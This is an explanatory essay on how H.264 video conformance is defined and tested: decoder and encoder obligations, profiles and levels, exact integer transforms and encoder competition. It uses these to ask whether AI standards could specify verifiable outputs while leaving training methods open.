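# Can AI Standards Fix the Output and Leave the Method Open? Lessons from H.264 Conformance Testing

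## What a video standard fixes and what an AI standard might fix

H.264, also known as Advanced Video Coding, is an international standard for compressed digital video. Broadcasters, streaming services and makers of videoconferencing equipment use it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes the standard as H.264. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a matching text as ISO/IEC 14496-10. A joint team of engineers began finalising the standard in 2001, and the ITU approved the first edition in May 2003. The edition now in force, ITU's *Advanced video coding for generic audiovisual services* (2026), is the sixteenth.

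A television, a phone and a laptop from different manufacturers can play the same H.264 file and produce the same decoded pictures, whether the file came from a cheap camera chip or a streaming company's data centre. The standard fixes the format of the compressed data and the result of decompressing it, but not the method of compression. Anyone who wants smaller files or better pictures can invent their own method and keep it secret.

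A standard for artificial intelligence (AI) might work the same way, setting out results that an outsider can check and letting developers train and design their systems as they like. Whether it could depends a good deal on which part of an AI system is matched to which part of a video system, and there is more than one way to match them.

### Encoders, bitstreams and decoders

An uncompressed ninety-minute film in high definition would fill about 840 gigabytes, at roughly two million pixels per picture, three bytes per pixel and 25 pictures a second. An encoder is a program or device that compresses video into a sequence of bits called a bitstream. A decoder turns the bitstream back into pictures.

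An H.264 encoder works through each picture in blocks of 16 by 16 brightness samples, with their corresponding colour samples. It predicts each block either by copying an area from a picture it has already coded, shifted by a distance that the format records to a quarter of a sample, or by extending the edges of neighbouring areas in the same picture. The encoder subtracts the prediction from the real block and keeps the difference. It then applies a mathematical transform that turns the difference into a set of numbers, and rounds them coarsely, so that many become zero. This rounding, called quantisation, permanently removes detail, and a well-designed encoder removes the detail that viewers are least likely to miss. Finally, the encoder packs the remaining numbers and the shifts into as few bits as it can.

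The decoder has the easier job. It reads the shift, fetches the predicted block, reads the correction and adds the two:

decoded block = prediction + correction

The decoder then smooths the edges between blocks with a filter that the standard defines. It never has to search for anything.

H.264 leaves the encoding method open. To encode a ball rolling across a lawn, one encoder might compare hundreds of positions in several earlier pictures to find the best match for the ball. The encoder in a doorbell camera might try only a handful, accept a poor match and send a larger correction. The bitstreams will differ in size and picture quality, but both can be valid. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Coding of audio-visual objects — Part 10* (2025), the twin of H.264, places encoding algorithms, motion search and the encoder's quantisation outside the document. In a related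 video standard, ISO/IEC (2022) define an encoder only as an "embodiment of a process that produces a bitstream". The ITU publishes a working encoder and a reference decoder, the software against which bitstreams and other decoders are tested, but conformance does not require the use of either program (ITU, 2016).

Conformance means meeting every binding, or "normative", requirement of a standard; the explanatory parts are "informative". H.264's companion document, which also sets out a non-exhaustive test procedure, defines conformance differently for encoders and decoders (ITU, 2016). An encoder conforms if the bitstreams it generates conform. A decoder conforms if it can properly decode all bitstreams that obey the standard's constraints. The encoder's maker is therefore responsible only for what the encoder actually produces, while the decoder's maker is responsible for handling bitstreams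 from any valid encoder, including one that nobody has built yet.

Requiring a decoder to handle "all bitstreams" would be impractical without limits, so the standard sets them through profiles and levels. A profile is a subset of the format's features. A level caps quantities such as picture width times picture height times pictures per second. A manufacturer claims that its decoder conforms to a particular profile and level, so the promise that any player can play any video holds within those limits.

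Within them, the decoder's output must be bit-exact, meaning identical in every bit. Earlier video standards allowed small differences between decoders, and H.264 was the first to remove them. The builder again decides how the decoder produces the right pictures. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — General video coding — Part 1* (2020), which specifies a more recent video format, accepts any decoding process whose output pictures are identical to those of the process it describes.

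The standard does not cover picture quality at all. A crude encoder that turns a sharp film into blurry blocks can still conform, and every conforming decoder will then produce exactly the same picture.

### Training, weights and inference

Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple operations, such as multiplication and addition. Its weights are the numbers that determine what it does. Large networks have billions of weights, and engineers don't set them one by one.

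Training sets those values. Developers usually begin with random weights, run the network on examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Then they do it again, a very large number of times. If *w* stands for all the weights and *L(w)* for the error, the simplest version of each step replaces *w* with

*w* − *η*∇*L(w)*

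where ∇*L(w)* points in the direction in which the error grows fastest and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Developers have many choices to make here, among them the examples, the measure of error, the shape of the network and the moment to stop. Two teams with the same aim will end up with different weights.

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. The model's weights ordinarily stay fixed during this process. For a language model, the input is text, and each pass through the network produces a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The choice is often partly random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

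In practice, people use AI systems, which consist of one or more models and the software around them. This software may add standing instructions, filter the outputs or connect a model to a search engine.

### Performance standards and process standards

A performance standard specifies the required result and leaves the method open. For example, a standard for tables might set the load a table must bear without tipping or breaking. A process standard specifies how a product must be designed, built or managed. A kitchen-hygiene code that requires cooks to wash their hands and log the fridge temperature is a process standard, because an inspector can find a breach without testing the food.

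Both kinds of standard are possible for AI. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) draws a similar distinction between product specifications, which cover things such as robustness and fail-safe design, and process specifications, which shape the setting in which people research, develop and deploy AI. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because a product specification can prescribe either a result or a design, such as the number of legs on a table.

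International trade rules already favour performance requirements over design requirements. Article 2.8 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, obliges member governments to frame technical regulations, wherever appropriate, "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics". This matters for trade because a regulation that prescribes a design can shut out a foreign product that does the job equally well in another way. The *Multilateral Agreements resulting from the trade negotiations of 1973-1979*, which predate the World Trade Organization, contain nearly the same sentence but apply it to standards as well as technical regulations. It is less certain how far Article 2.8 applies to AI, because it covers products, and a model that customers reach only as an online service may not count as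 one.

The corresponding rule for ISO and IEC standards is in Part 2 of the two organisations' Directives, the manual for everyone who drafts their documents. ISO/IEC (2021) tell drafters to express requirements as performance whenever possible, because this leaves "maximum freedom for technical development". Their example, also a table, contrasts a design requirement, "The table shall have four wooden legs", with a performance version that gives criteria for stability and strength under a stated test. Drafters should usually leave out manufacturing requirements and rely on tests of the finished product.

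Under the same clause, drafters who specify performance must take care not to omit an important feature. They must also consider that performance tests can become complicated, expensive and slow. In some fields, such as pressure vessels, somebody has to inspect the manufacturing process itself.

The next clause of the Directives is stricter and allows only requirements that can be verified objectively. Drafters may not write "sufficiently strong", because that is a matter of opinion. They also may not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test method can verify the claim in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee is no substitute for the test. A clause requiring an AI system to be "sufficiently safe" would fail for the same reason as the clause about the table, unless its drafters could supply the test. The 2021 wording appears to be current,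 because the companion Part 1, in the edition from the Japanese standards bodies (JISC/JSA, 2026), still refers to the 2021 edition of Part 2.

H.264 follows the performance principle only in part. For decoders, it specifies a result, which is that they produce the correct pictures. But it specifies the design of the bitstream format down to the last bit, because independently built machines must be able to use the same format. The Directives allow this because they let the choice of what to standardise depend on the aim, and they list compatibility as one of the aims. Anyone who wants to copy H.264's freedom of method in another field should therefore expect to fix an interface in great detail too.

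### Three ways to draw the comparison

None of the comparisons below is the position of an established school of thought. MPAI, a standards body set up in 2020 to write AI standards in the style of the video ones, is the closest thing to a real attempt. The comparisons differ in what they treat as the counterpart of the video decoder, and so in what a standard would fix.

**Running a model as decoding.** In this analogy, training corresponds to encoding, the weights to the bitstream, and inference to decoding. Training, like video encoding, is a computationally intensive search with many free choices, and it produces data that other people's machines can use. A standard based on this analogy would fix the file format for the weights and network structure, and the arithmetic for running the model. Given the same weights, input and rule for any random draws, every conforming machine would have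 to produce the same output, either bit for bit or within a stated tolerance. Chip makers, cloud providers and authors of inference software would be the ones to claim conformance. The standard would not restrict training data or methods, or set requirements for the quality of the model, so weights that produce false or harmful answers could still conform, just as a bitstream that encodes an ugly picture can.

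**The AI system as a decoder.** In this version, the system's input, such as a question, an X-ray image or an instruction, takes the place of the bitstream, and the standard prescribes the response. The standard could name a single correct output for some inputs but would have to describe a class of acceptable outputs for others. For example, a system asked for the highest safe dose of a medicine might have to either give the figure on the official label or decline and refer the user to a pharmacist. Testers would send the system a set of inputs and check its responses against the standard, using a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a given output is correct. The developer could use any network, any data and any training method, or no neural network at all. If the standard followed the H.264 rule for decoders, a claim of conformance would cover every input within the standard's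 scope, including those no tester had tried.

**The AI system as an encoder.** Here the system's output corresponds to the bitstream. The standard defines what makes an output acceptable and supplies a verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects a single output without using information about how it was made. Suppose a school asks an AI system for a timetable. The verifier checks that no teacher is in two rooms at once, that no class exceeds the size of its room, and that every pupil gets the required hours of each subject. It can check every timetable before anyone uses it, and the school discards any that fail. As with an H.264 encoder, the developer would be responsible only for the outputs the system actually generates. The standard would not prescribe a particular timetable, so two systems could return quite different ones for the same school and both conform, even if one were much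 more convenient for the teachers.

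## How H.264 conformance is defined and tested

H.264 conformance testing rests on three documents. H.264 itself defines the bitstream format and the decoding process. H.264.1 specifies the conformance tests and includes the test bitstreams. H.264.2 provides the reference software, a decoder and an encoder with their source code. Suehring writes in *New release of H.264/AVC reference software JM 16.2* that the software is mainly meant to demonstrate the standard, and does not recommend it as fast software for practical use. The ITU makes compliance with H.264 voluntary.

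H.264 takes precedence over the other two documents. The ITU (2016) gives H.264's requirements precedence over the behaviour of the reference software, and an early draft of the conformance text, ISO/IEC (2003), said that H.264 prevails if the two texts contradict each other. Bugs in the reference software therefore do not change the standard. In July 2005 the Joint Video Team, the engineers who wrote the standard, published a list of known faults in the software, including a reported mismatch between its encoder and decoder in one mode. Later editions of H.264.2 included more bug fixes.

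Another video format, xvc, defines conformance by its reference decoder instead. A bitstream conforms if and only if the current version of that decoder accepts it and reports that it conforms. A decoder conforms if its output is identical to the reference decoder's output for every conforming bitstream. Nobody can then argue that the reference decoder is wrong, but its bugs become correct behaviour, and a new release can change which bitstreams conform.

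The edition of H.264.1 now in force dates from February 2016. The detailed wording of the procedure below comes from Suzuki (2004), in *Draft Text of H.264/AVC Conformance Specification*, and from its published twin, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2005), which describes the same tests. The procedure very probably still stands. The contents list that the ITU (2012) published for a later edition has the same clauses in the same order, and the changes that the ITU records up to 2016 are corrections and test bitstreams for new profiles. One phrase did become more cautious. The 2004 draft has tests "designed to verify" that products meet the requirements, while the scope of the 2016 edition, as the ITU words it, has tests "designed to indicate" this. (The summary of the same edition keeps "verify", so perhaps not much hangs on it.)

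### Two unequal claims

Symbols help show how claiming conformance for an encoder differs from claiming it for a decoder. Let *C* be the set of all bitstreams that meet the standard, and let *C*(*p*, *l*) be the subset that a decoder for profile *p* and level *l* must handle. For each *b* in *C*, let *S*(*b*) be the pictures that the standard specifies.

An encoder *E* conforms if, for every video *v* that it encodes,

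*E*(*v*) ∈ *C*

A decoder *D* conforms to profile *p* and level *l* if, for every *b* in *C*(*p*, *l*),

*D*(*b*) = *S*(*b*)

The encoder's maker decides which members of *C* the encoder produces. For example, H.264 lets an encoder send the samples of a block as they are, with no prediction and no transform. An encoder that sent every block this way would not compress the video, but it could still conform if its bitstreams stayed within the limits of their level. This is because the standard does not guarantee any particular quality or file size.

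The decoder's maker has no such control. Even the lowest level in the first edition allowed 64,000 bits per second, and there are 2^64,000 sequences of that length. Most are not valid video, but the valid ones are still far too many for any laboratory to test.

### Profiles and levels

Profiles and levels limit what a decoder must support. A decoder must support all the features in its profile, but an encoder may use any subset of them.

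The first edition had three profiles. Baseline, the simplest, suited video calls. It left out prediction from two pictures at once, special tools for interlaced television, and the more elaborate of the two methods for packing numbers into bits, which typically saves 5 to 15 percent of the data. Main included all of these but dropped some Baseline features that help video survive a bad network, such as sending spare copies of parts of a picture. A Main decoder could therefore fail on a valid Baseline bitstream. Extended had nearly all the features of both, but not the more elaborate packing method.

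The ITU has since added more profiles. High, added in 2005, allows larger transform blocks, and Suzuki's draft requires a High decoder to play Main bitstreams as well. Constrained Baseline followed in 2009, and *Information technology* (2025), the current ISO/IEC counterpart of H.264, describes it as a common subset of several earlier profiles. The ITU has also removed a profile, High 4:4:4, which it introduced in 2005 and withdrew in 2006.

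A level limits how much work a video can demand of a decoder. *MPEG-4 Advanced Video Coding* (Ohm and Sullivan, 2005) counts 15 levels and lists what they restrict, including the number of 16-by-16 blocks per picture and per second, the bit rate, the memory for decoded pictures and the vertical range of the motion shifts. A high-definition picture of 1920 by 1080 samples, for instance, is 120 blocks wide and 68 high, with the last row padded because 1080 is not a multiple of 16. That makes 8,160 blocks per picture and, at 25 pictures a second, 204,000 per second. A decoder whose level allows fewer blocks is not required to play the video.

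Every bitstream carries codes that identify its profile and level. A player can read these codes at the start and refuse a bitstream that the player's claimed profile and level do not cover.

### Testing a bitstream

The only step in the official test of a bitstream is to run it through the reference decoder, which must not report any error or breach of the standard. The test exempts bitstreams with transmission errors, since these errors will very likely make a bitstream invalid regardless of what the encoder did.

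According to ISO/IEC, a pass gives "only a strong presumption" that the bitstream conforms. This presumption covers only the requirements that the reference decoder checks, and it excludes three annexes of H.264, including the one on buffering. Testers who want more assurance may need other verifiers with more complete checks.

Such a verifier has to read the whole bitstream and extract every value that the decoding process uses, but it can often skip the decoding. For example, if a motion shift exceeds the range that the level allows, the verifier can reject the bitstream as soon as it reads that value, without reconstructing a picture.

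H.264.1 has procedures for testing bitstreams and decoders but no separate one for encoders. Given enough time, an encoder's maker can test every bitstream the encoder has produced, but the claim that the encoder conforms also covers bitstreams it has not yet produced.

### Testing a decoder

A decoder test starts with conformance bitstreams, which the ITU publishes alongside H.264.1. Each comes in a zip file with a short description, a readable trace of its contents, and either the correct decoded pictures or their hashes. A hash is a short value computed from data, and two sets of pictures that differ in even one sample will almost certainly have different hashes.

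In what H.264.1 calls the static test, the tester runs the bitstream through the decoder under test and checks that every sample of the output is identical to the corresponding sample in the supplied pictures. If the file contains hashes, the tester computes the same kind of hash from the decoder's output and compares the two. If the file contained neither pictures nor hashes, the tester would compare the output with that of the reference decoder. None of these comparisons requires anyone to judge whether the picture looks right.

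Under the 2004 draft, a decoder must pass with every bitstream in the suite for its profile and level. Even a small error on one bitstream invalidates its claim to conformance.

The suite is organised by feature. Suzuki's draft has more than 170 entries, some covering two or three bitstreams, and each entry specifies what the bitstream contains, which stage of decoding it exercises and what the test is for. Many differ from a simpler one in a single respect, as these five do:

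| Test bitstream | Contents |
|---|---|
| AVCNL-1 | Pictures that use no other picture for prediction, with the edge-smoothing filter off |
| AVCNL-3 | As AVCNL-1, plus prediction from other pictures |
| AVCBA-3 | As AVCNL-3, with the filter on |
| AVCFC-1 | As AVCBA-3, with the decoded pictures cropped |
| AVCBS-1 | As AVCBA-3, plus prediction from two pictures at once |

If a decoder passes AVCNL-3 and fails AVCBA-3, the fault is almost certainly in the filter. This makes the suite useful to engineers building a decoder as well as to anyone checking a finished one. Other bitstreams change the coarseness of the rounding from block to block, split pictures into many separately coded pieces, or test the commands that manage the decoder's memory.

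Project participants had also tried out the early test bitstreams by exchanging them, and *Editor's Proposed Draft* (Suzuki, 2003) adopted specifications that had already been through this exchange. This was a sensible precaution, because an error in a test bitstream could make a correct decoder fail the test.

The static test requires reading the decoded samples, but a finished television or phone may have no connection for doing so. In that case, according to ISO/IEC, the manufacturer should run the test during design and development. An outsider with only the finished product may therefore have to rely on the manufacturer's word for the most demanding part of the evidence.

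The standard does not cover how the decoded video is displayed. A television can sharpen the picture or make grass look greener after decoding, and its decoder can still conform.

### Order, timing and the buffer model

H.264 defines two kinds of decoder conformance. *Output order conformance* requires a decoder to output all the required pictures, with the right sample values and in the right order. The standard specifies the order because an encoder may send pictures in a different order from the one viewers see, for example when a picture is predicted from a later one. *Output timing conformance* also requires the decoder to output each picture at the right time. Output order conformance is enough for a program that converts video files overnight, but a broadcast receiver also needs to keep up with the broadcast.

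Specifying timing requires agreement on how fast data arrives and how much of it a decoder can store. Annex C of H.264 provides this through a hypothetical reference decoder, a mathematical model that is separate from the reference software. The model has two buffers. The coded picture buffer holds incoming bits until it is time to decode them. The decoded picture buffer holds decoded pictures that are waiting for display or are still needed to predict later pictures.

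Suppose the coded picture buffer holds 1,000,000 bits, data arrives at 1,000,000 bits per second, and the video has 25 pictures per second. The buffer fills for one second before decoding begins. The model then removes all the bits of one picture every 1/25 of a second, and 40,000 new bits arrive between removals.

An encoder now uses 300,000 bits for each of four pictures in a row. Removing the first picture leaves 700,000 bits in the buffer. Another 40,000 bits arrive before each later removal, so the second removal leaves 440,000 and the third leaves 180,000. When the fourth picture is due, the buffer holds only 220,000 of its 300,000 bits, so the decoder cannot show it on time. Under these settings the bitstream does not conform, even though each picture would decode correctly if the decoder waited.

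The model thus constrains the encoder too. A decoder maker who matches the model's memory and timing can be sure that every conforming bitstream within the chosen level will fit.

The dynamic test checks output timing. The tester delivers the bits at the proper rate and checks that every picture comes out on time and that the buffers stay within the model's limits. For test bitstreams that carry no timing information, the procedure supplies default values, such as the highest bit rate and the largest buffers that the level allows. A decoder must pass both the static and the dynamic test with the whole suite to claim output timing conformance.

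### Why an exact match is possible

Earlier video standards did not require decoders to produce identical pictures. They used a transform based on cosines, most of which a computer can store only approximately. The drafters considered an exact match to the ideal inverse transform impractical, so they required decoders to match it only within an error tolerance. As a result, each decoder design produced slightly different pictures.

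A decoding error of one brightness step would hardly matter in a single picture, but it carries over into later ones. An encoder predicts each picture from its own decoded copy of earlier pictures, on the assumption that the decoder has the same copy. If the decoder's copy is one step too bright, its prediction will be too, and the correction in the bitstream won't fix this because the encoder calculated it from a different copy. If every picture adds another step in the same direction, the two copies will be 25 steps apart after one second of video at 25 pictures per second. In practice, some errors cancel, and a picture coded without prediction from other pictures removes the accumulated error. Between such pictures, the encoder's and decoder's copies drift apart and the picture quality gets worse.

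H.264's drafters replaced the cosine transform with an approximation that uses only whole numbers. Ohm and Sullivan credit this change with eliminating drift, provided no data is lost or damaged in transmission.

The basic inverse transform works on a block of four by four numbers. It treats each row in turn, then each column of the result. For a row (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*), the decoder first computes four intermediate values, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number:

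*e* = *a* + *c*

*f* = *a* − *c*

*g* = ⌊*b*/2⌋ − *d*

*h* = *b* + ⌊*d*/2⌋

The output is (*e* + *h*, *f* + *g*, *f* − *g*, *e* − *h*).

Take the row (64, 11, 0, 0), with numbers made up for the purpose. Here *e* and *f* are both 64. Half of 11 is 5.5, which rounds down to 5, so *g* is 5, and *h* is 11. The output is

(64 + 11, 64 + 5, 64 − 5, 64 − 11) = (75, 69, 59, 53)

A machine that kept the fraction would get 69.5 and 58.5 in the middle, and one that rounded up would get 70 and 58. Any of these methods might be reasonable, but the standard allows only one result. It defines halving as moving the binary digits one place to the right and dropping the last, which turns 1011 (eleven) into 101 (five). Under the same rule, half of −11 is −6, although ordinary whole-number division in many programming languages would give −5.

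A discrepancy this small can change the picture. After processing the columns, the decoder divides each number by 64 and rounds to the nearest whole number. Suppose the first number in the row had been 90 instead of 64 and the block's other rows were all zero. The second output would be 95 under the standard's rule and 96 in a decoder that rounded up. The column pass would copy that value down the column, and the final division would turn 95 into 1 and 96 into 2. The decoder that rounded up would make four samples one step too bright and fail the static test.

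The rest of the decoding process is just as explicit. Suzuki's 2003 draft requires identical samples because integer operations define the whole process. *Draft ITU-T Recommendation and Final Draft International Standard of Joint Video Specification* (Wiegand and Sullivan, 2003) defines even the bookkeeping, such as which blocks belong to which region of a picture, with integer formulas and short passages of pseudocode.

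The tests can therefore require an exact match only because of how the format is designed. Stricter tests could not have produced an exact match under the older standards, which did not define a single correct picture for a decoder to match.

### What the decoder's maker may still choose

Decoder makers may use any method that gives the right pictures, and some methods save a good deal of work. For example, in smooth areas such as a clear sky, often only the first of the sixteen numbers in a four-by-four transform block is not zero. The transform's row and column passes then only copy that number into all sixteen positions, so a decoder can skip both passes, do the final division once and write the result sixteen times. The standard also allows a different design, which might process many blocks at once on a special-purpose chip.

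According to BDTI, a firm that sells a benchmark for H.264 decoders, competing vendors offer decoders as software, hardware or a combination of the two, and buyers have had trouble comparing their performance because vendors measure it differently. Conformance establishes whether a decoder's pictures are correct, but not how fast it runs beyond its level's minimum, how much power it uses or what it costs.

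### Passing the tests and decoding everything

A claim that a decoder conforms covers every bitstream within its profile and level, but the decoder is tested on only a short list of them. The ITU describes the tests in H.264.1 as "non-exhaustive". A decoder could pass them all and still have a fault that appears only when several features occur together in a way that no test bitstream includes. In principle, a program could also pass the static test by recognising each published bitstream and playing back stored pictures, without being able to decode anything else, though no serious manufacturer would build one.

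A decoder could have passed every test in the first version of H.264.1, the conformance suite for H.264, while lacking a required feature. The ITU approved that version in March 2005, and a correction that September added tests for some required features it had left untested. The 2012 edition corrected minor errors in the test bitstreams and the accompanying text.

According to an editor's note in Suzuki's 2003 draft, the test bitstreams should stress each stage of the decoder, but the collection did not include an "evil bitstream". The note doesn't define the term. It presumably means a valid bitstream designed to push a decoder to its limits, where a weak design would probably break.

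New features can also be added after the tests are published. In October 2016, eight months after the current edition of H.264.1 and its test suites, the ITU added three levels for larger pictures, and in 2017 it added another profile. If a profile and level have no suite, the rule that a decoder must pass every bitstream in the suite has no effect, but the decoder must still decode everything that profile and level allow. Most of the later additions to H.264 are less of a problem because they concern optional messages that travel with the video. One group describes neural-network filters that a player can apply after decoding, and ISO/IEC state that messages of this family do not affect the conformance rules in Annex C.

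Neither the conformance claim nor the tests cover damaged bitstreams. ISO/IEC recommend that a decoder resume as soon as possible after a loss and conceal the missing parts of the picture. This recommendation is informative, not binding, so two conforming decoders can respond quite differently to the same damaged bitstream.

For valid bitstreams, the gap between the claim and the tests has been tolerable partly because any later dispute has a definite answer. If a film plays badly on one television, an engineer can check whether the bitstream is valid and falls within the television's profile and level, then work out from H.264 what every sample should be. One run of the reference decoder is usually enough, and if someone suspects an error in that program, they can check its output against the text of the standard, which is authoritative. If the bitstream passes both checks and the television's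 decoder outputs different samples, the decoder doesn't conform, whatever tests it has passed.

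## What leaving the encoder open achieved

A decoder has one correct output for each bitstream, but an encoder can turn the same film into an enormous number of valid bitstreams. Some are far larger than others or produce a far worse picture.

### What an encoder decides

For each block of 16 by 16 samples, the encoder chooses whether to predict the block whole, in halves or in quarters. It can split the quarters again, down to pieces of 4 by 4. Smaller pieces follow a waving arm more closely, but each needs its own shift, which takes up bits.

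The encoder also chooses the kind of prediction. Sullivan and Wiegand's *Video Compression* lists nine ways to predict a 4-by-4 piece from its neighbours in the same picture. The encoder can take the neighbours' average or extend them in one of eight directions. A block has sixteen of these pieces, which gives 9^16 combinations, or almost two million billion. A high-definition picture has 8,160 blocks, so no encoder tries every combination.

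Encoders also need shortcuts for motion search. Checking every whole-sample shift of up to 16 samples in each direction takes 33 × 33 = 1,089 comparisons per block for each earlier picture, before any refinement to quarter samples. *X264* (Merritt and Vanam, 2017) describes a faster method used in x264, a free encoder begun in 2004. The method starts from up to ten guesses, such as the shifts of neighbouring blocks, tries positions close to the best one, and stops early if none of them is better.

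The encoder then picks one of 52 settings for quantisation, the rounding that removes detail. The rounding step doubles every six settings, so each setting is about 12 percent coarser than the one before. According to Sullivan and Wiegand, moving up one setting often cuts the bit rate by roughly 12 percent.

Finally, the encoder has to divide its bits among the pictures. In one mode, x264 goes through the whole film once to estimate how complex each picture is, then allocates bits in proportion to complexity raised to the power 0.6. A picture ten times as complex as another therefore gets about four times as many bits. The formula is empirical, and another encoder could use a different one. An encoder for live broadcasts can't read ahead and has to extrapolate from the pictures it has already processed.

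### Weighing distortion against bits

Each choice affects two quantities. Distortion, *D*, measures how far the decoded block is from the original, for example as the sum of the squared differences between their samples. Rate, *R*, is the number of bits the choice uses. Lowering one usually raises the other. Rate-distortion optimisation puts both on a single scale:

*J* = *D* + *λR*

The encoder calculates *J* for each candidate option and chooses the one with the lowest value. The number *λ* (lambda) sets how much extra distortion is acceptable to save one bit.

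Suppose option A splits a block into small pieces and has *D* = 100 and *R* = 40. Option B keeps the block whole and has *D* = 130 and *R* = 20.

| *λ* | *J* for option A | *J* for option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 + 40 = 140 | 130 + 20 = 150 | A |
| 2 | 100 + 80 = 180 | 130 + 40 = 170 | B |

The options tie at *λ* = 1.5, where A's 20 extra bits add 30 to *J* and the distortion they remove subtracts 30. An encoder would use a high *λ* for video sent over a slow phone connection and a low *λ* for a disc. The bitstream contains only the chosen option, not *λ* or *J*, and it conforms whichever option the encoder chose.

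An encoder can use the same sum to choose how to round. Merritt and Vanam give the example of a transformed number equal to 1.8 rounding steps. The nearest whole number is 2, but x264 also tries 1. Rounding to 1 raises the squared error from 0.04 to 0.64 but usually takes fewer bits, so x264 chooses 1 if *λ* times the bits saved is more than 0.60. In their tests, the most thorough form of this search used 5 percent fewer bits than simple rounding and increased encoding time by 31 percent.

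Choosing the lowest *J* block by block doesn't give the best possible film, because later pictures copy from earlier ones. A blurry block that saves bits now may need many more bits for corrections over the next two seconds. Calculating all these effects together would take far too long, so encoders ignore most of them or estimate them roughly, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Minimizing *J* has lasted well as a method, and developers used it from the start of work on H.265, the successor to H.264, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Rate Distortion Optimization (RDO) for Encoder Control*.

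### Measuring quality outside the standard

H.264 has no scale for picture quality, so anyone comparing encoders has to supply one. The most direct method is to ask viewers. In *MPEG-4 AVC/H.264 Video Codecs Comparison 2010*, Vatolin, Kulikov and Parshin (2010) had 42 people rate compressed versions of five clips from 0 to 100. The viewers could play the original of each clip for comparison, and they also rated an unlabelled copy of it.

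Viewer panels are slow and expensive, so engineers mostly rely on formulas that compare the decoded video with the original. A simple and widely used one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding samples, and 255 is the largest possible difference between eight-bit samples. If every sample is wrong by five steps, the MSE is 25 and the PSNR is about 34 decibels. PSNR weights an error in a face the same as an error in a hedge. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure instead, and matches human judgement better.

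VMAF, short for Video Multi-Method Assessment Fusion, is a more recent metric from Netflix. It uses a model trained on viewers' ratings to combine several measurements of the picture and its motion into a score, normally from 0 to 100.

An encoder can usually raise any of these scores by spending more bits, so a fair comparison has to hold quality constant. BD-rate, or Bjøntegaard delta rate, is the average percentage difference in bit rate between two encoders at equal quality. The tester encodes the same video at several bit rates with each encoder, fits a curve to each set of results, and averages the gap over the range of quality that both encoders reach, from *q*₁ to *q*₂:

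BD-rate = exp[ (1 / (*q*₂ − *q*₁)) ∫ ln(*R*_new(*q*) / *R*_old(*q*)) d*q* ] − 1

*R*(*q*) is the bit rate an encoder needs for quality *q*. A BD-rate of −20 percent means the new encoder needs a fifth fewer bits on average. Vatolin and colleagues compared encoders more simply, by taking the ratio of the areas under the two curves.

### Gains within an unchanged format

In an early test, Merritt and Vanam compared x264 with the reference encoder on 19 low-resolution clips. They allowed both encoders the same number of earlier pictures to copy from and chose the remaining settings for the best PSNR. x264 was about 50 times faster on average. It needed fewer bits than the reference encoder at PSNRs above 38 decibels and up to 5 percent more below that, so the gain was mainly in speed. Merritt was one of x264's developers, which may have biased the test, but x264 would be much faster even if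 bias had inflated the difference considerably.

Vatolin, Kulikov and Parshin's *MPEG-4 AVC/H.264 Video Codecs Comparison* (2010), the main report on the Moscow State University test, is more independent. It covers eight clips, four from films at DVD resolution or below and four in high definition. Most of the developers supplied their own settings, and the rules set minimum encoding speeds. The table shows how many bits five H.264 encoders needed to reach the same SSIM as XviD, a well-regarded encoder for an older format, relative to the bits XviD needed.

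| Encoder | Bits needed at equal SSIM (XviD = 100) |
|---|---|
| x264 | 60 |
| MainConcept | 72 |
| DivX H.264 | 75 |
| Intel MediaSDK | 84 |
| Elecard | 86 |

x264 thus needed 30 percent fewer bits than Elecard in the same format. Part of its lead came from an option that tuned it for SSIM. With PSNR as the metric, MainConcept did about as well or better, and Vatolin and colleagues concluded that no encoder could be best on both metrics with the same settings. The viewers did put x264 first, though. On a hard-to-compress battle scene, they gave it 6.59 on the chart's ten-point scale, against 4.85 for Elecard and 9.47 for the original. An x264 option meant to please the eye scored slightly worse on average than x264 without it.

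Vatolin and colleagues also ran five versions of x264, from 2005 to 2010, on that battle scene. Each version beat the one before on SSIM but not on PSNR, because x264's developers had chosen settings that favored SSIM for the tests. The developers attributed much of their 2010 lead to "macroblock-tree" rate control, a feature added in August 2009 that spends more bits on blocks that later pictures will copy. Viewers could benefit from it without replacing their players. In 2006, Vatolin, Kulikov and Parshin had used a single version of the reference decoder for every encoder's bitstreams in *Third Annual MSU MPEG-4 AVC/H.264 Video Codec Comparison*.

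x264 came first again in MSU Graphics & Media Lab's *Seventh MPEG-4 AVC/H.264 Video Codecs Comparison* (2011) and in the lab's *Eighth MPEG-4 AVC/H.264 Video Codecs Comparison* (2012), while the order behind it changed both times. Elecard, fifth in 2010, was third in 2011. The lab used different clips in 2011, so this doesn't prove that Elecard's encoder had improved, but the field was clearly still competitive eight years after the standard came out.

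Researchers are still improving H.264 compression in 2026, now with neural networks. *SCENE* (2026) describes a network that enhances video for ordinary encoders, with a VMAF BD-rate of −32 percent for H.264. On another metric, a variant of SSIM, the bit rate at equal quality rose by 6 to 11 percent, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on whether VMAF is the right measure of quality. *A Projection-Based Surrogate Gradient Interpretation for Neural Codec Wrappers* (2026) reports savings of up to 36 percent in VMAF BD-rate from neural filters around x264. That best case involved shrinking the video to quarter scale before encoding, so although the H.264 decoder stays the same, the gain also depends on enlarging the video after decoding.

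Better encoders can't remove every limit of a format. According to the consultancy Vcodex's *An Overview of H.264 Advanced Video Coding*, a disc that holds about two hours of film in the older MPEG-2 format should hold four hours or more in H.264. *Video Quality Evaluation Methodology and Result of AV2 Compression Performance* (2026) found that the newer AV2 format needs, on average, about 30 percent to over 40 percent less bitrate than its predecessor, AV1, for the same VMAF quality score, depending on the material. Those savings require new decoders, and the test software took 33 times as long to encode and nearly four times as long to decode.

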